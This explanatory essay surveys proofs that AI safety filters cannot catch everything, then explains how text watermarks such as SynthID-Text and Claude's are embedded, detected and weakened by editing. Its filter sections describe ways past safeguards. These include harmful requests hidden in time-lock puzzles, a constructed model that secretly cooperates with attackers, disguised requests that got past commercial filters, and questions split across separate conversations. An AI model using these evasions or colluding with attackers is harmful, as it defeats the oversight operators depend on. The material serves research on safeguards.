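Ball and colleagues use a version that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996. Suppose the setter multiplies two secret primes, 7 and 11, and publishes the product, 77, with a starting number, 2. The solver must square 2 a thousand times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The sequence begins 2, 4, 16, 25, 9, and the thousandth squaring gives 9, which opens the box. The setter can get the same answer with four squarings. A thousand squarings raise 2 to the power 2^1000, but anyone who knows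 the primes can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 16, and raising 2 to the power 16 takes four squarings. A solver could soon find the primes behind a number as small as 77, so real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long.

Cryptographers believe the puzzle has no shortcut because decades of work have not produced one, though nobody has proved this. A large quantum computer would break this version of the puzzle. Researchers have since designed puzzles that may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with those.

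The proof uses the randomness in how language models generate text. A model chooses each token partly at random, so a program that writes innocent prompts could produce an enormous number of different ones. A request locked in a time-lock puzzle looks like random digits, and Ball and colleagues show that such digits can replace the random choices, producing a prompt that reads like any other innocent one. They then construct a model that recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. The filter receives the same prompt but does not have enough time to solve the puzzle, and nothing else in the prompt reveals the request.

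A filter in this position rejects hidden harmful requests about as often as it rejects innocent prompts. If it wrongly rejects 1% of innocent prompts, it catches about 1% of the harmful ones. The share of its rejections that are correct is then about the same as the share of all prompts that are harmful (the base rate), as it would be if the operator rejected prompts at random.

### Results for other kinds of filter

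Ball and colleagues also prove four companion theorems. Several cover every filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Cryptographers usually define an efficient program this way, and the definition includes filters more powerful than the model.

| What the filter does | Special condition | Assumption | Filters covered |
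|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects prompts (main theorem) | None | Repeated squaring has no shortcut | Those much faster than the model |
| Rejects prompts | Attacker and model share a secret key | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | All polynomial-time filters |
| Rejects prompts | The model has a public key that attackers can use | Public-key encryption exists | All polynomial-time filters |
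| Rejects answers | The proof constructs the definition of harm as well as the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | Polynomial-time filters, even slower than the model |
| Rewrites prompts | The rewriting stays within a fixed class of edits | A watermark can survive those edits | Efficient filters |

The results for keys need weaker cryptographic assumptions than the main theorem, but they require a model that cooperates with the attacker. The result on rewriting relies on hidden patterns that survive editing, and watermarks with this property are hard to build in practice.

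For output filters, Ball and colleagues focus on harm that becomes apparent only later. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from clients with certain characteristics. Detecting that harm might require predicting the plan's effects. The theorem is less informative about more familiar cases, because its proof uses a definition of harm that makes harmful answers unrecognisable. A reader with the right training can often recognise dangerous instructions from the text alone.

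### What the theorem leaves open

Ball and colleagues show that anyone could take an existing model and build an altered version that a fast prompt filter cannot protect. They do not show that any company's model behaves like the altered version, so the theorem matters most to a buyer who hopes to make an untrusted model safe by adding a filter. The proof is narrower than the claim in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology.

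Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have caused real losses. They cite a 2016 theft of over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw that had once looked like a theoretical curiosity. That is a good reason to examine the weakness, but it doesn't show how often deployed filters fail. The theorem would hold whether a filter failed once in a billion real prompts or every day.

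Some practical evidence suggests that the gap in computing power matters. According to Quanta Magazine, Jaiden Fairoze, a researcher at Berkeley, and his collaborators disguised forbidden requests so that a chatbot could decode them but its filter could not. The disguised requests got past filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The disguise involved no real cryptography, so a somewhat better filter could have caught it, whereas a time-lock puzzle would defeat any filter that doesn't run long enough to solve it.

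*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports proofs about particular toxicity filters, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, rather than about invented models. The researchers defined regions of harmful content in the classifiers' internal representations, then checked mathematically whether each classifier would flag everything in a region. Every classifier had holes, meaning parts of a region that it would not flag. The proofs establish that a hole exists, but not how easily an attacker could find a text that falls into it.

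### Which premises hold for deployed filters

A small classifier that checks prompts before they reach a much larger model fits the theorem's premises well. Companies choose such filters because they take little compute to run, and the theorem applies to them for the same reason.

The main theorem does not apply to a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would make the model redundant, but a company might reasonably trust a large classifier that only outputs a score more than an equally large model that writes answers and takes actions. The company would have to pay for both. The companion theorems would still apply, even to such a filter, if the model secretly cooperated with attackers.

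Filters that read the model's activations, such as the probes in Anthropic's newer system, escape the formal theorem for a different reason. The theorem limits only the filter's running time, so a copy of the model's weights would not help a fast filter. Reading activations as the model runs could help, because by the time the model obeys a hidden request, it has solved the puzzle and the request is somewhere in its activations. The filter therefore does not have to solve the puzzle itself.

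The theorem does not cover classifiers that read a model's activations, but these classifiers still cannot guarantee safety in the worst case. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which describes a method for steering a model away from unsafe activations, gives two reasons. Developers train the classifier on a finite set of examples, while the possible activations are practically unlimited. Activations that look safe at one layer can also lead to unsafe text after later layers process them.

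The main theorem also covers only filters that check the prompt. The constructed model answers the hidden request openly, so a filter that checks the answer could catch it. An attacker could respond by asking the model to disguise the answer too. Earlier work examined this possibility.

### Why no program can always judge meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish rules about form, such as a ban on listed words, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for illegal acts. A program can always check a rule about form, but they argue that rules about meaning are in general undecidable, which means no program can give the right yes-or-no answer in every case.

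Language models now write large amounts of computer code, but no filter can block all malicious programs and pass all others. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about a program's input and output behaviour, and a filter would have to answer such a question to separate malicious programs from the rest.

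Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and produce answers of limited length. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that, for a model that could produce any finite text, an error-free filter is possible exactly when some program can decide, for each text, whether it breaks the policy. If no such program exists, any filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many harmless texts.

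A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes may still make them rarely. It could judge correctly every program that anyone will ever write and err only on far longer ones. Amer and colleagues therefore stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error. If answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and a table could in principle list the right verdict for each, although it would be far too large to build. Amer and colleagues also identify a practical case in which exact enforcement is possible. A monitor that can see and stop every action before an AI agent takes it can enforce a ban on listed actions without predicting what a program will do.

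Glukhov and colleagues give a separate proof, based on encoding, for answers of limited length. Suppose a model can apply any code to its answer, and the user may know how to reverse a code that the filter has never seen. Any harmless-looking answer could then be an encoded version of a forbidden one, so a filter that must block every encoded version of forbidden answers has to block everything or nothing. Glukhov and colleagues note that this proof, which assumes the filter sees only the answer, does not cover filters that also consider the prompt, as exchange classifiers do, because the prompt may contain the instructions for the code.

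In June 2026 the US agency NIST announced a still broader claim, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) derives this from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The unprovable statement in Vassilev's proof is that no program below a certain length can output a given prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without proving this. A filter that rejects everything would block every adversarial prompt, so the claim needs at least a condition that the filter accept innocent prompts, like the one in the 2025 theorem.

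All these results also assume a rule that sorts every text into forbidden or permitted. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, but point out that users, developers and regulators may disagree about what the rule should be. Enforcing a rule perfectly would not settle that disagreement.

### Harmful wholes made of harmless parts

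Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a user can get around even a filter that makes no errors by asking for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and combining them into something the filter would have blocked.

Suppose, for example, that a town has hidden a prize in one of its 64 parks, and its visitor chatbot must not reveal which one. A printed rhyme hints that the park has a pond, a bandstand and four other features. A player asks the chatbot which parks have ponds, then in a new conversation which have bandstands, and so on. If each answer rules out half the remaining parks, six answers leave only one. Each answer is ordinary visitor information, and a filter that blocked questions about ponds would keep the chatbot from helping visitors who need that information.

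The example supports the argument, but the player succeeds only because the rhyme reveals which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. A list of parks with ponds is useless to someone without the rhyme. Glukhov and colleagues concede this point with an extreme case: a model that can output every letter of the alphabet reveals no secrets, because a user who could arrange the letters into the secret would already know it. The chatbot also adds little if a free leaflet lists the same features. The danger therefore depends on how much the user already knows and what else is available, which researchers have to assess case by case.

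Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the argument experimentally in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and measured how much a small attacking model learned from a larger, filtered one. In biology, one attacking model learned about twice as much by splitting questions up as by jailbreaking (0.95 against 0.43 on their scale) and set off the filter less often. In chemistry, the same model's advantage from splitting questions up was small enough to be due to chance.

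A provider can also provably limit what users learn, but the limit makes the chatbot less useful. If each answer gives away at most a fixed amount of forbidden information, a series of answers gives away at most the sum of those amounts, plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. One way to stay within such a limit is to withhold answers at random. In the treasure hunt, if a player has no idea which of the 64 parks holds the prize, a direct answer would give away 6 bits of information, since six yes-or-no answers identify one park in 64. To keep the average to 0.6 bits, the chatbot could give its real answer one time in ten and otherwise stay silent. Honest visitors whose questions fell under the same rule would also get an answer only one time in ten.

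### Harmful answers that training makes rare

A related question is whether refusal training can remove harmful answers altogether, leaving the filter nothing to catch. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) address this in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* using a model's support, the set of answers the model gives a probability above zero. Training is support-preserving if every answer that was possible before remains possible afterwards, however unlikely.

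Their first theorem follows almost directly from this definition. If harmful answers had a probability above zero before training, and training only multiplies that probability by positive numbers, it stays above zero. The theorem does not apply to a system that sets some probabilities to exactly zero, for instance by excluding the least likely tokens. It also doesn't limit how small the probability can be. If one answer in a trillion were harmful and a service gave a billion answers a day, users would see a harmful one about every three years.

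Dutt and colleagues then add a filter that can query the model only a limited number of times per prompt. They argue, with proof sketches, that some harm must get through. In one sketch, they assume that one-way functions exist and construct models whose harmful answers depend on a hidden feature, much as Ball and colleagues do. Another sketch gives a worst-case minimum rate of harm proportional to *d*/*m*, where *d* measures how complicated the harmful category is and *m* is the number of times the filter queries the model. This minimum halves whenever *m* doubles.

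Their general conclusion, that every such filter leaves some harm, also holds only if the filter has to choose one of the model's own answers, a condition they do not state. A filter that may return a standard refusal can bring harm to zero by always refusing. The filters on commercial services can refuse, so the practical question is how many useful answers they block.

In experiments with real models, Dutt and colleagues let filters choose among up to 64 candidate answers, and used keywords to decide which answers counted as harmful. With the simplest filter, a small Llama model's rate of harmful answers fell from 42% with one candidate to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For a much larger Nemotron model, it fell from 24% to 12% and then 9%. They interpret this levelling off as a floor, but the theory does not explain a floor this high. If the Llama model had a 42% chance of giving a harmful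 answer to every prompt, a filter that recognised harm perfectly would have only harmful answers among its 16 candidates less than once in a million prompts. The plateau more likely reflects prompts to which the model nearly always gives harmful answers, or the filter's crude method of judging risk, which also relied on keywords.

### Raising the attacker's cost

None of these theorems rules out measures that force attackers to use more resources. NIST's announcement describes the aim as a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates and preparations to limit the damage from successful attacks, advice that does not depend on his proof.

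The difficulty of breaking a safeguard can serve as a guarantee only if the developer specifies who the attacker is. Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and a specified adversary, instead of promising that a system will never produce a given output. The AI Security Institute comes close to this when it reports how long its own experts' jailbreaks took, since it specifies the attackers, the task and the time.

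The difficulty of getting past a filter can also be measured in money. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, an attacker will fail 99 times on average before succeeding. If the attacker also loses an account with each failure, and replacing it costs $20, the average cost of a successful attack rises by $1,980, even though the filter is no more accurate. This figure holds only until somebody publishes a working method, so the developer has to measure the cost again after each new attack and each update.

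Cryptographers also rely on making attacks take a lot of work, but they can set the amount in advance. The maker of a time-lock puzzle can double the solver's work by doubling the number of squarings, with almost no extra work of their own. Filter designers have no such setting, so they can find out how much harder a change has made an attack only by having people attack the new version.

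## How a text watermark is written and detected

A text watermark hides a signal in the random choices a model makes while it writes an answer, much as the program in Ball and colleagues' proof hides a request in the random choices it makes while writing a prompt. The company that runs the model makes the model's choices depend on a secret key, and anyone with the key can later test whether a text fits it. The test doesn't depend on what the text means, so its designers can calculate in advance how often it will flag unmarked text, which nobody can do for a filter that judges whether a text is harmful.

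### How a key replaces the dice

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "grey" or "overcast". Normally, the software uses a random number to choose between them. With a watermark, it calculates that number from the secret key and the last few tokens, using a pseudorandom function. This function always returns the same output for the same input, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key. Anthropic compares this to playing a board game with successive digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who later sees the full list of moves can work out that the game probably used pi.

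To check a finished text, the detector recalculates the same numbers at each token from the key and the preceding tokens, then scores how well the token fits them. It needs only the key and the text, not the model or the user's prompt. If the software uses four preceding tokens and someone copies a paragraph from the middle of an answer, the detector can still score all but the first four tokens. Text that a person writes without the key fits the numbers no better than chance.

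### Aaronson's 2022 proposal

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised what he believes was the first watermark for language models in autumn 2022, while on leave at OpenAI. As Aaronson recalls in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, his colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested it, but OpenAI's leadership decided against using it, mostly because they feared customers would switch to a competitor that didn't watermark its text. Aaronson never published a paper on the method. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail and builds Meta's watermark on it.

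The pseudorandom function gives every token in the vocabulary a number *R* between 0 and 1. If *p* is the probability that the model assigns to a token, the software picks the token with the highest value of

*R*^(1/*p*)

Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.7. Then "grey" scores 0.5^(1/0.6), or about 0.32, and "overcast" scores 0.7^(1/0.4), or about 0.41, so the software writes "overcast". Different preceding words would give different numbers, and the software might then write "grey". Averaged over all possible keys, the rule picks "grey" exactly 60% of the time, as ordinary sampling would.

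The winning token tends to have a number close to 1. The detector therefore adds up −ln(1 − *R*) for the tokens in the text. In unmarked text each term averages 1, so 200 tokens score about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. Marked text scores higher. The unmarked total follows a known gamma distribution, so whoever runs the detector can set the threshold for any false-positive rate they want.

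The method's main drawback is that the key removes all randomness from the model's output. The same prompt always produces the same answer, and if a phrase recurs, the model can get stuck in a loop. Sander and colleagues restore some variety by switching at random between two keys.

### The green list and a worked test

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a simpler method in 2023. At each step, the key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, and the software makes the green tokens somewhat more probable. A word that is green in one sentence may be red in the next, so readers can't spot the mark by looking for favourite words. The detector counts how many tokens are green. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Haste, Less Speed*, give the standard test, which is equivalent to

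*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Here *g* is the number of green tokens, *T* is the total number of tokens and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. *z* is how many standard deviations the green count is above the number expected by chance.

If half the vocabulary is green at each step, an unmarked text of 200 tokens will have 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, *z* is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. By the normal approximation, the chance of a count this high in unmarked text is about 1 in 90,000. With only 50 tokens and the same share of green tokens (65%), *z* would be about 2.1 and the chance about 1 in 60.

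The calculation assumes that every token is a separate piece of evidence. A text that repeats a phrase also repeats its scores, so a detector should count each repeated sequence only once. Even at this threshold, checking a million unmarked texts should produce about 11 false alarms.

The green list changes how often the model uses each token. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and another 10%, and the software doubles the weight of green tokens. If both tokens are green or neither is, their probabilities don't change. If only the likelier token is green, its probability rises to 94.7%. If only the other is green, the likelier token's probability falls to 81.8%. The likelier token's probability averages 89.1% over these four equally likely cases, so the less likely token appears slightly more often than it would without the watermark.

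### Tournament sampling

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that avoids this bias. The software draws several candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and enters them in a knockout tournament. For each round, it uses the key and the preceding four tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score wins each match, and ties are broken at random.

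Raschka (2026) illustrates the scores with the sentence about the weather:

| Candidate | Probability | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A three-round tournament needs eight entrants. Suppose the software draws "grey" four times, "overcast" twice, and "gloomy" and "cloudy" once each. In round 1, "grey" beats "overcast", two copies of "grey" meet and one advances, "overcast" ties with "gloomy" and advances, and "cloudy" ties with the last "grey" and advances. In round 2, "overcast" beats one "grey", and the other "grey" ties with "cloudy" and advances. In the final, "grey" beats "overcast" by 1 to 0, and the software writes "grey".

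The detector looks up the scores of each token in the text and averages them over all rounds. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text, because a token with high scores is more likely to win.

The tournament introduces no bias because the scores are as likely to favour one contestant as the other. In the example with probabilities of 90% and 10%, both contestants in a match are the more likely token 81% of the time. They differ 18% of the time, and the more likely token wins half of those matches. It therefore wins 90% of matches overall, which equals its original probability. Matches with more than two contestants would produce a stronger mark, but they would change the tokens' probabilities.

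Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. Playing out every round would take about a billion draws per token, so software can instead calculate how each round changes the probabilities. On one of Google's smaller models, this made generating text 0.57% slower. The software switches to ordinary randomness whenever the same four tokens recur within an answer, because the same scores would otherwise favour the same word each time.

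Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Each company's tests favour its own design, so it is hard to say which is easiest to detect. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Aaronson's method at the same length of text, while Sander and colleagues found that their extension of Aaronson's method was easier to detect than SynthID-Text.

### Why predictable text carries little signal

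A watermark can only affect a choice that exists. In a single round of the tournament, the two contestants are sometimes the same token. The probability of this is *C*, the sum of the squared token probabilities. When it happens, the winner's score is 1 half the time, as in unmarked text. When the contestants differ, the winner scores 1 unless both scored 0, which gives a probability of ¾. The overall probability that the winner scores 1 is therefore

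*C*/2 + 3(1 − *C*)/4 = ½ + (1 − *C*)/4

The bias that the detector looks for is (1 − *C*)/4. If one token is certain, *C* is 1 and the bias is zero.

Halving the bias quadruples the number of tokens needed for detection. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts and misses 5% of marked ones needs about (1.986/bias)² tokens, if every token offers the same choice and the scores are independent. With token probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, *C* is 0.38 and the bias is 0.155, so the detector needs about 164 tokens. With probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, *C* is 0.9418 and the bias is about 0.0146, so it needs about 18,600 tokens, the length of a short book.

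Aaronson's method has the same limitation. Sander and colleagues prove that a marked text's expected score exceeds the unmarked average by at least 0.645 times the text's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its words were. For 200 tokens, the minimum difference is about 133 points with the first set of probabilities and 17 with the second. Scores for unmarked text of that length have a standard deviation of 14.

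Factual answers contain many forced word choices. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one word can follow "Principia". The watermark software can preserve the title without a way to identify facts, because nearly all the candidate words it chooses between will be "Mathematica". The sentences around the fact can still carry a signal.

Code is harder to generalise about. Anthropic says code generally carries less of the watermark than other text because a different term could break the program, though comments can be worded in different ways. Aaronson expects most code to have plenty of entropy, because programmers can name variables freely and solve small problems in several equivalent ways. A reader of his blog objected that models copy the conventions of existing code and that formatting tools standardise the spacing. Both could be right about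 different programs, so a detection rate measured on essays is a poor guide to the rate for code.

When Claude proofreads an essay, it mostly copies words the author has already chosen. If only one token in ten offers a free choice, like the one with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rest offer none, the average bias falls to a tenth and the length needed for detection rises a hundredfold, from 164 tokens to about 16,400. Translation is different because Claude chooses every word. Sander and colleagues reduce the problem of copied words by giving more weight to tokens where a second model estimates there was a real choice, and by searching for marked passages within a longer document.

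Detection also depends on temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before the software chooses a token. At temperature zero the software always takes the likeliest token, so it cannot embed these watermarks. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested Aaronson's method on three open models. The best existing detector missed 0.7% of watermarked 400-token texts at a temperature of 0.7 but 15.1% at 0.3. A chi-squared test, which compares the whole spread of scores with what chance would produce, missed 2.9% at the lower temperature and wrongly flagged 0.9% of human texts. It benefits from the repetition that is common at low temperatures.

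The 164-token figure is for one round, and further rounds get more evidence from each token. But Chen and colleagues prove that each round also uses up some of the available choice, so later rounds add less. They found that deliberately weakening every round improved detection overall. For ordinary SynthID-Text on a small Llama model, their measurements show how much length matters:

| False-positive rate | Marked texts detected, 150 tokens | Marked texts detected, 250 tokens |
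|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 75.1% | 93.8% |
| 0.01% | 68.3% | 88.4% |
| 0.001% | 61.9% | 83.5% |

Watermarks may become harder to detect as AI models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human ratings can increase that certainty. An unedited answer from a better model could then need to be longer to provide the same evidence of a watermark.

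### Four properties that people confuse

Researchers prove several kinds of guarantees with similar names about watermarks. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) warn in *Watermarking* that these guarantees are not interchangeable. The same scheme can be "undetectable" to people without the key and "detectable" to people with it.

| Property | Meaning | A scheme that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves quality unchanged | Averaged over keys, every possible answer is as probable as it would be without the watermark | SynthID-Text, with two contestants per match and no marking of repeated contexts |
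| Undetectable without the key | No efficient program can tell marked answers from unmarked ones, even after seeing many | The scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir |
| Detectable with the key | The key holder can find marked text at stated rates of false positives and misses | The green list |
| Survives edits | Detection still works after a stated kind and amount of editing | Christ and Gunn's scheme based on pseudorandom codes, which tolerates changes to a fixed fraction of tokens |

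If a watermark is undetectable without the key, no efficient test can show that it lowers quality, because a measurable drop would reveal the mark. However, a watermark can preserve quality and still be detectable without the key. SynthID-Text preserves the probability of each single answer, but Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that it makes separate answers less varied. The same four words produce the same scores in every answer, so someone who sent one prompt thousands of times could look for words that come up suspiciously often.

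Christ, Gunn and Zamir avoid such repetition by computing their numbers from a much longer and less predictable stretch of text. But their detector works only if long blocks stay exactly as the model wrote them, so the scheme is weak against edits. The green-list watermark is easy to detect with the key, but it changes the model's probabilities. So a company that advertises one of these properties has not promised the other three.

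### Does watermarking make writing worse?

Google tested the effect on quality with real users of its chatbot, Gemini. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million responses. The share of ratings that were thumbs-up was 0.01% higher with the watermark, and the share that were thumbs-down was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on correctness, helpfulness or three other measures. Sander and colleagues found no perceptible difference for Meta's watermark in 6,000 comparisons across five languages.

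Despite these results, Anthropic's watermark drew criticism when the company announced it in August 2026. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), the technology blogger John Gruber argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, giving the example of "he leaped at the chance" and "he jumped at the opportunity". He wants a model to choose the better phrase every time, and argued that a watermark must sometimes choose a worse word over a better one, so "by definition it must make text worse". He dismissed the Gemini ratings, arguing that nobody gives an answer a thumbs-down for naming bananas where pineapple would have been slightly better. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* likewise accused AI companies of treating words as interchangeable.

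Aaronson replied that an answer is only "a cloud of probabilities" until the software chooses, so there is no single original text for the watermark to spoil, and that a pseudorandom choice is no worse than a random one. In Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing*, Daniel Jalkut similarly argues that a random number generator's output would be just as random if it reversed the digits of every number. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the watermark has no downside in practice, though he concedes that it would make text at least slightly worse if models always gave the same answer to the same prompt.

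Gruber's objection is correct for the method he described, which favours words on a green list. It is wrong for the two-contestant tournament, which on average chooses the better phrase exactly as often as the unmarked model does. In Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), he wrote that he knew models choose at random, but argued that this randomness exists to improve the prose, whereas the watermark's randomness serves another purpose. The purpose does not change the probabilities, so any benefit of random choice remains. He also took the weaker marking of code as a sign that Anthropic values precision more in programs than in prose. The formula for the bias gives a simpler explanation, which is that the signal fades wherever the model is nearly certain, in prose as much as in code.

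Gruber is right that thumbs-up ratings are a crude measure. They would reveal a watermark that made answers clumsy or wrong, but probably not one that made them slightly less apt. The side-by-side comparisons are more sensitive, and the proof is the strongest evidence. However, the proof covers one answer at a time and averages over keys, while a company may use one key for a long time. A thousand people who ask for the first line of a story could get less varied lines than they would without the watermark, even if no single line is worse. The proof also applies to Claude only if Anthropic's version meets the original's conditions. Anthropic says it changes only the source of randomness and that internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but its announcement includes no data from those tests.

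Some of Gruber's objections would stand even if the watermark had no effect on quality. He thinks a tool should not choose his words for any purpose but his own, and he objects to a mark that only the holder of a secret key can check. Mowshowitz answers the first objection by noting that companies already shape their models for many reasons besides the customer's wishes, including to comply with the law and prevent harm.

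### What a positive result supports

A positive result supports only the conclusion that this provider's model probably processed some of the text. That conclusion assumes that nobody forged the mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* is more cautious, saying that the content "may have been processed by Claude".

The result does not show who wrote the text. Anthropic says the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that a mark may appear even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated a person's work. A novelist who translates her own book with Claude could get a strong positive on every page, even though the plot, characters and ideas are hers.

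The result doesn't establish who owns the text either, and it can't identify the user. Anthropic says neither its watermark nor its key contains information about a person, organisation or conversation. This is specific to Claude's design. Aaronson notes that a watermark could carry a few extra bits, such as the model's name or a timestamp.

A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the text may be too short, too predictable or too heavily edited for the watermark to be detected. It may also come from another company's model, which would have a different key. Delbianco and colleagues therefore propose that detectors report one of three outcomes: watermark supported, not supported, or inconclusive. Dathathri and colleagues similarly allow their detector to give no verdict on uncertain texts, which lowers the error rate on the rest.

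The chance that a flagged writer is innocent depends on the share of texts that are marked as well as on the score, so a 1-in-90,000 score does not mean a 1-in-90,000 chance of innocence. Suppose a university checks 100,000 essays of about 250 tokens, of which 1,000 are marked, and its detector performs as SynthID-Text did in Chen and colleagues' tests. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag 938 marked essays and 99 unmarked ones, so nearly one in ten flagged essays would be unmarked. At 0.001%, it would flag 835 marked essays and about one unmarked essay, but miss 165 marked ones.

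A watermark detector's false-positive rate should not depend on a person's writing style, because the key has no connection to their choice of words. Detectors that instead look for typical AI phrasing may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often, as Dathathri and colleagues note. Delbianco and colleagues caution that length, language and topic can still shift a watermark detector's scores, so a provider should check its calculated error rate on real unmarked texts of the kinds it expects to judge.

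## How watermarks are lost or forged

Chen and colleagues measured their SynthID-Text detection rates on unedited answers. In practice, people cut, correct and rephrase what a model gives them, and each change removes some of the watermark. Someone can also put a provider's watermark on text that its model did not generate, and a low false-positive rate on ordinary writing does not prevent this.

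### How editing weakens the signal

A detector calculates each token's score from the key, the token itself and the *h* tokens before it. If an editor has replaced any of these *h* + 1 tokens, the score is no better than a random number. When the editor replaces a share *d* of the tokens at random places, the chance that all *h* + 1 survive is

(1 − *d*)^(*h* + 1)

SynthID-Text scores each token using the four before it, so replacing one token in ten leaves 0.9^5, or about 59%, of the watermark's average signal. The number of tokens needed for detection is inversely proportional to the square of the signal, so it rises by a factor of 1/0.59², or about 2.9. In the earlier example with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, detecting a one-round watermark would take about 470 tokens instead of 164. If the editor replaced one token in five, it would take about 1,530.

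The detector can't distinguish damaged scores from intact ones, so the damaged scores stay in the average and dilute it. Detection therefore needs more than 1.7 times as much text, which would be enough if the detector could discard the damaged scores and keep the 59% that survive. Delbianco and colleagues, who derive the formula, found that ignoring this dilution makes a watermark look about twice as tolerant of editing as it is. In one of their examples, with 4,000 scored tokens, the true limit was 20% of tokens replaced, but the mistaken calculation would suggest that detection still works at 36%.

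The formula applies when replacements are independent and leave the length unchanged. Clustered edits do less damage. Rewriting one block of 20 tokens in a 200-token text spoils those 20 scores and the next four, about 12% of the total, whereas 20 scattered replacements spoil about 41%. The formula doesn't cover insertions, deletions, paraphrase or translation, so providers have to measure their effects.

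### When a detector should give no verdict

Delbianco and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated one-round tournament watermark. When 10% of tokens were replaced, their detector confirmed the watermark in only 24% of marked texts of 200 tokens and returned "inconclusive" for about two-thirds. A European code of practice calls for a watermark in texts longer than 200 tokens. The detector confirmed the watermark in 90% of marked texts of 3,200 tokens.

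The detector compares a disputed text's score with the scores of known unmarked and marked texts. Suppose the provider has 999 of each. If only four of the unmarked texts score at least as high as the disputed one, its score is rare enough to rule out "unmarked" at a 1% limit. If 300 of the marked texts score at least as low, the score is ordinary for a marked text, so the detector can't rule out "marked". It then reports that the evidence supports a watermark. If it can rule out only "marked", it reports "not supported". If it can rule out neither, the result is inconclusive. If it rules out both, Delbianco and colleagues also treat the result as inconclusive, and as a reason to look for an attack or a mismatch between software versions.

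In the simulation, the error limit was 1% for wrongly attributing a text to the provider and 10% for wrongly ruling the provider out, because a false accusation usually does more harm. Among marked texts of 1,600 tokens, the detector confirmed 88% when they were unedited and 3% when 40% of their tokens had been replaced. Nearly all the rest became inconclusive, and the rate of false attributions never exceeded 1.7%.

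Detecting a watermark in an edited text depends on comparing the text with other edited texts. When Delbianco and colleagues calibrated a detector on unedited texts and then replaced 15% of the tokens in the test texts, it rejected between 80% and 99.8% of the watermarked texts as "not supported". Edited texts score low compared with unedited watermarked texts, so the detector wrongly rules out a watermark. They recommend an inconclusive verdict for any text outside the range of editing used in calibration. But a provider who receives a disputed text without the original often can't know how much it has been edited.

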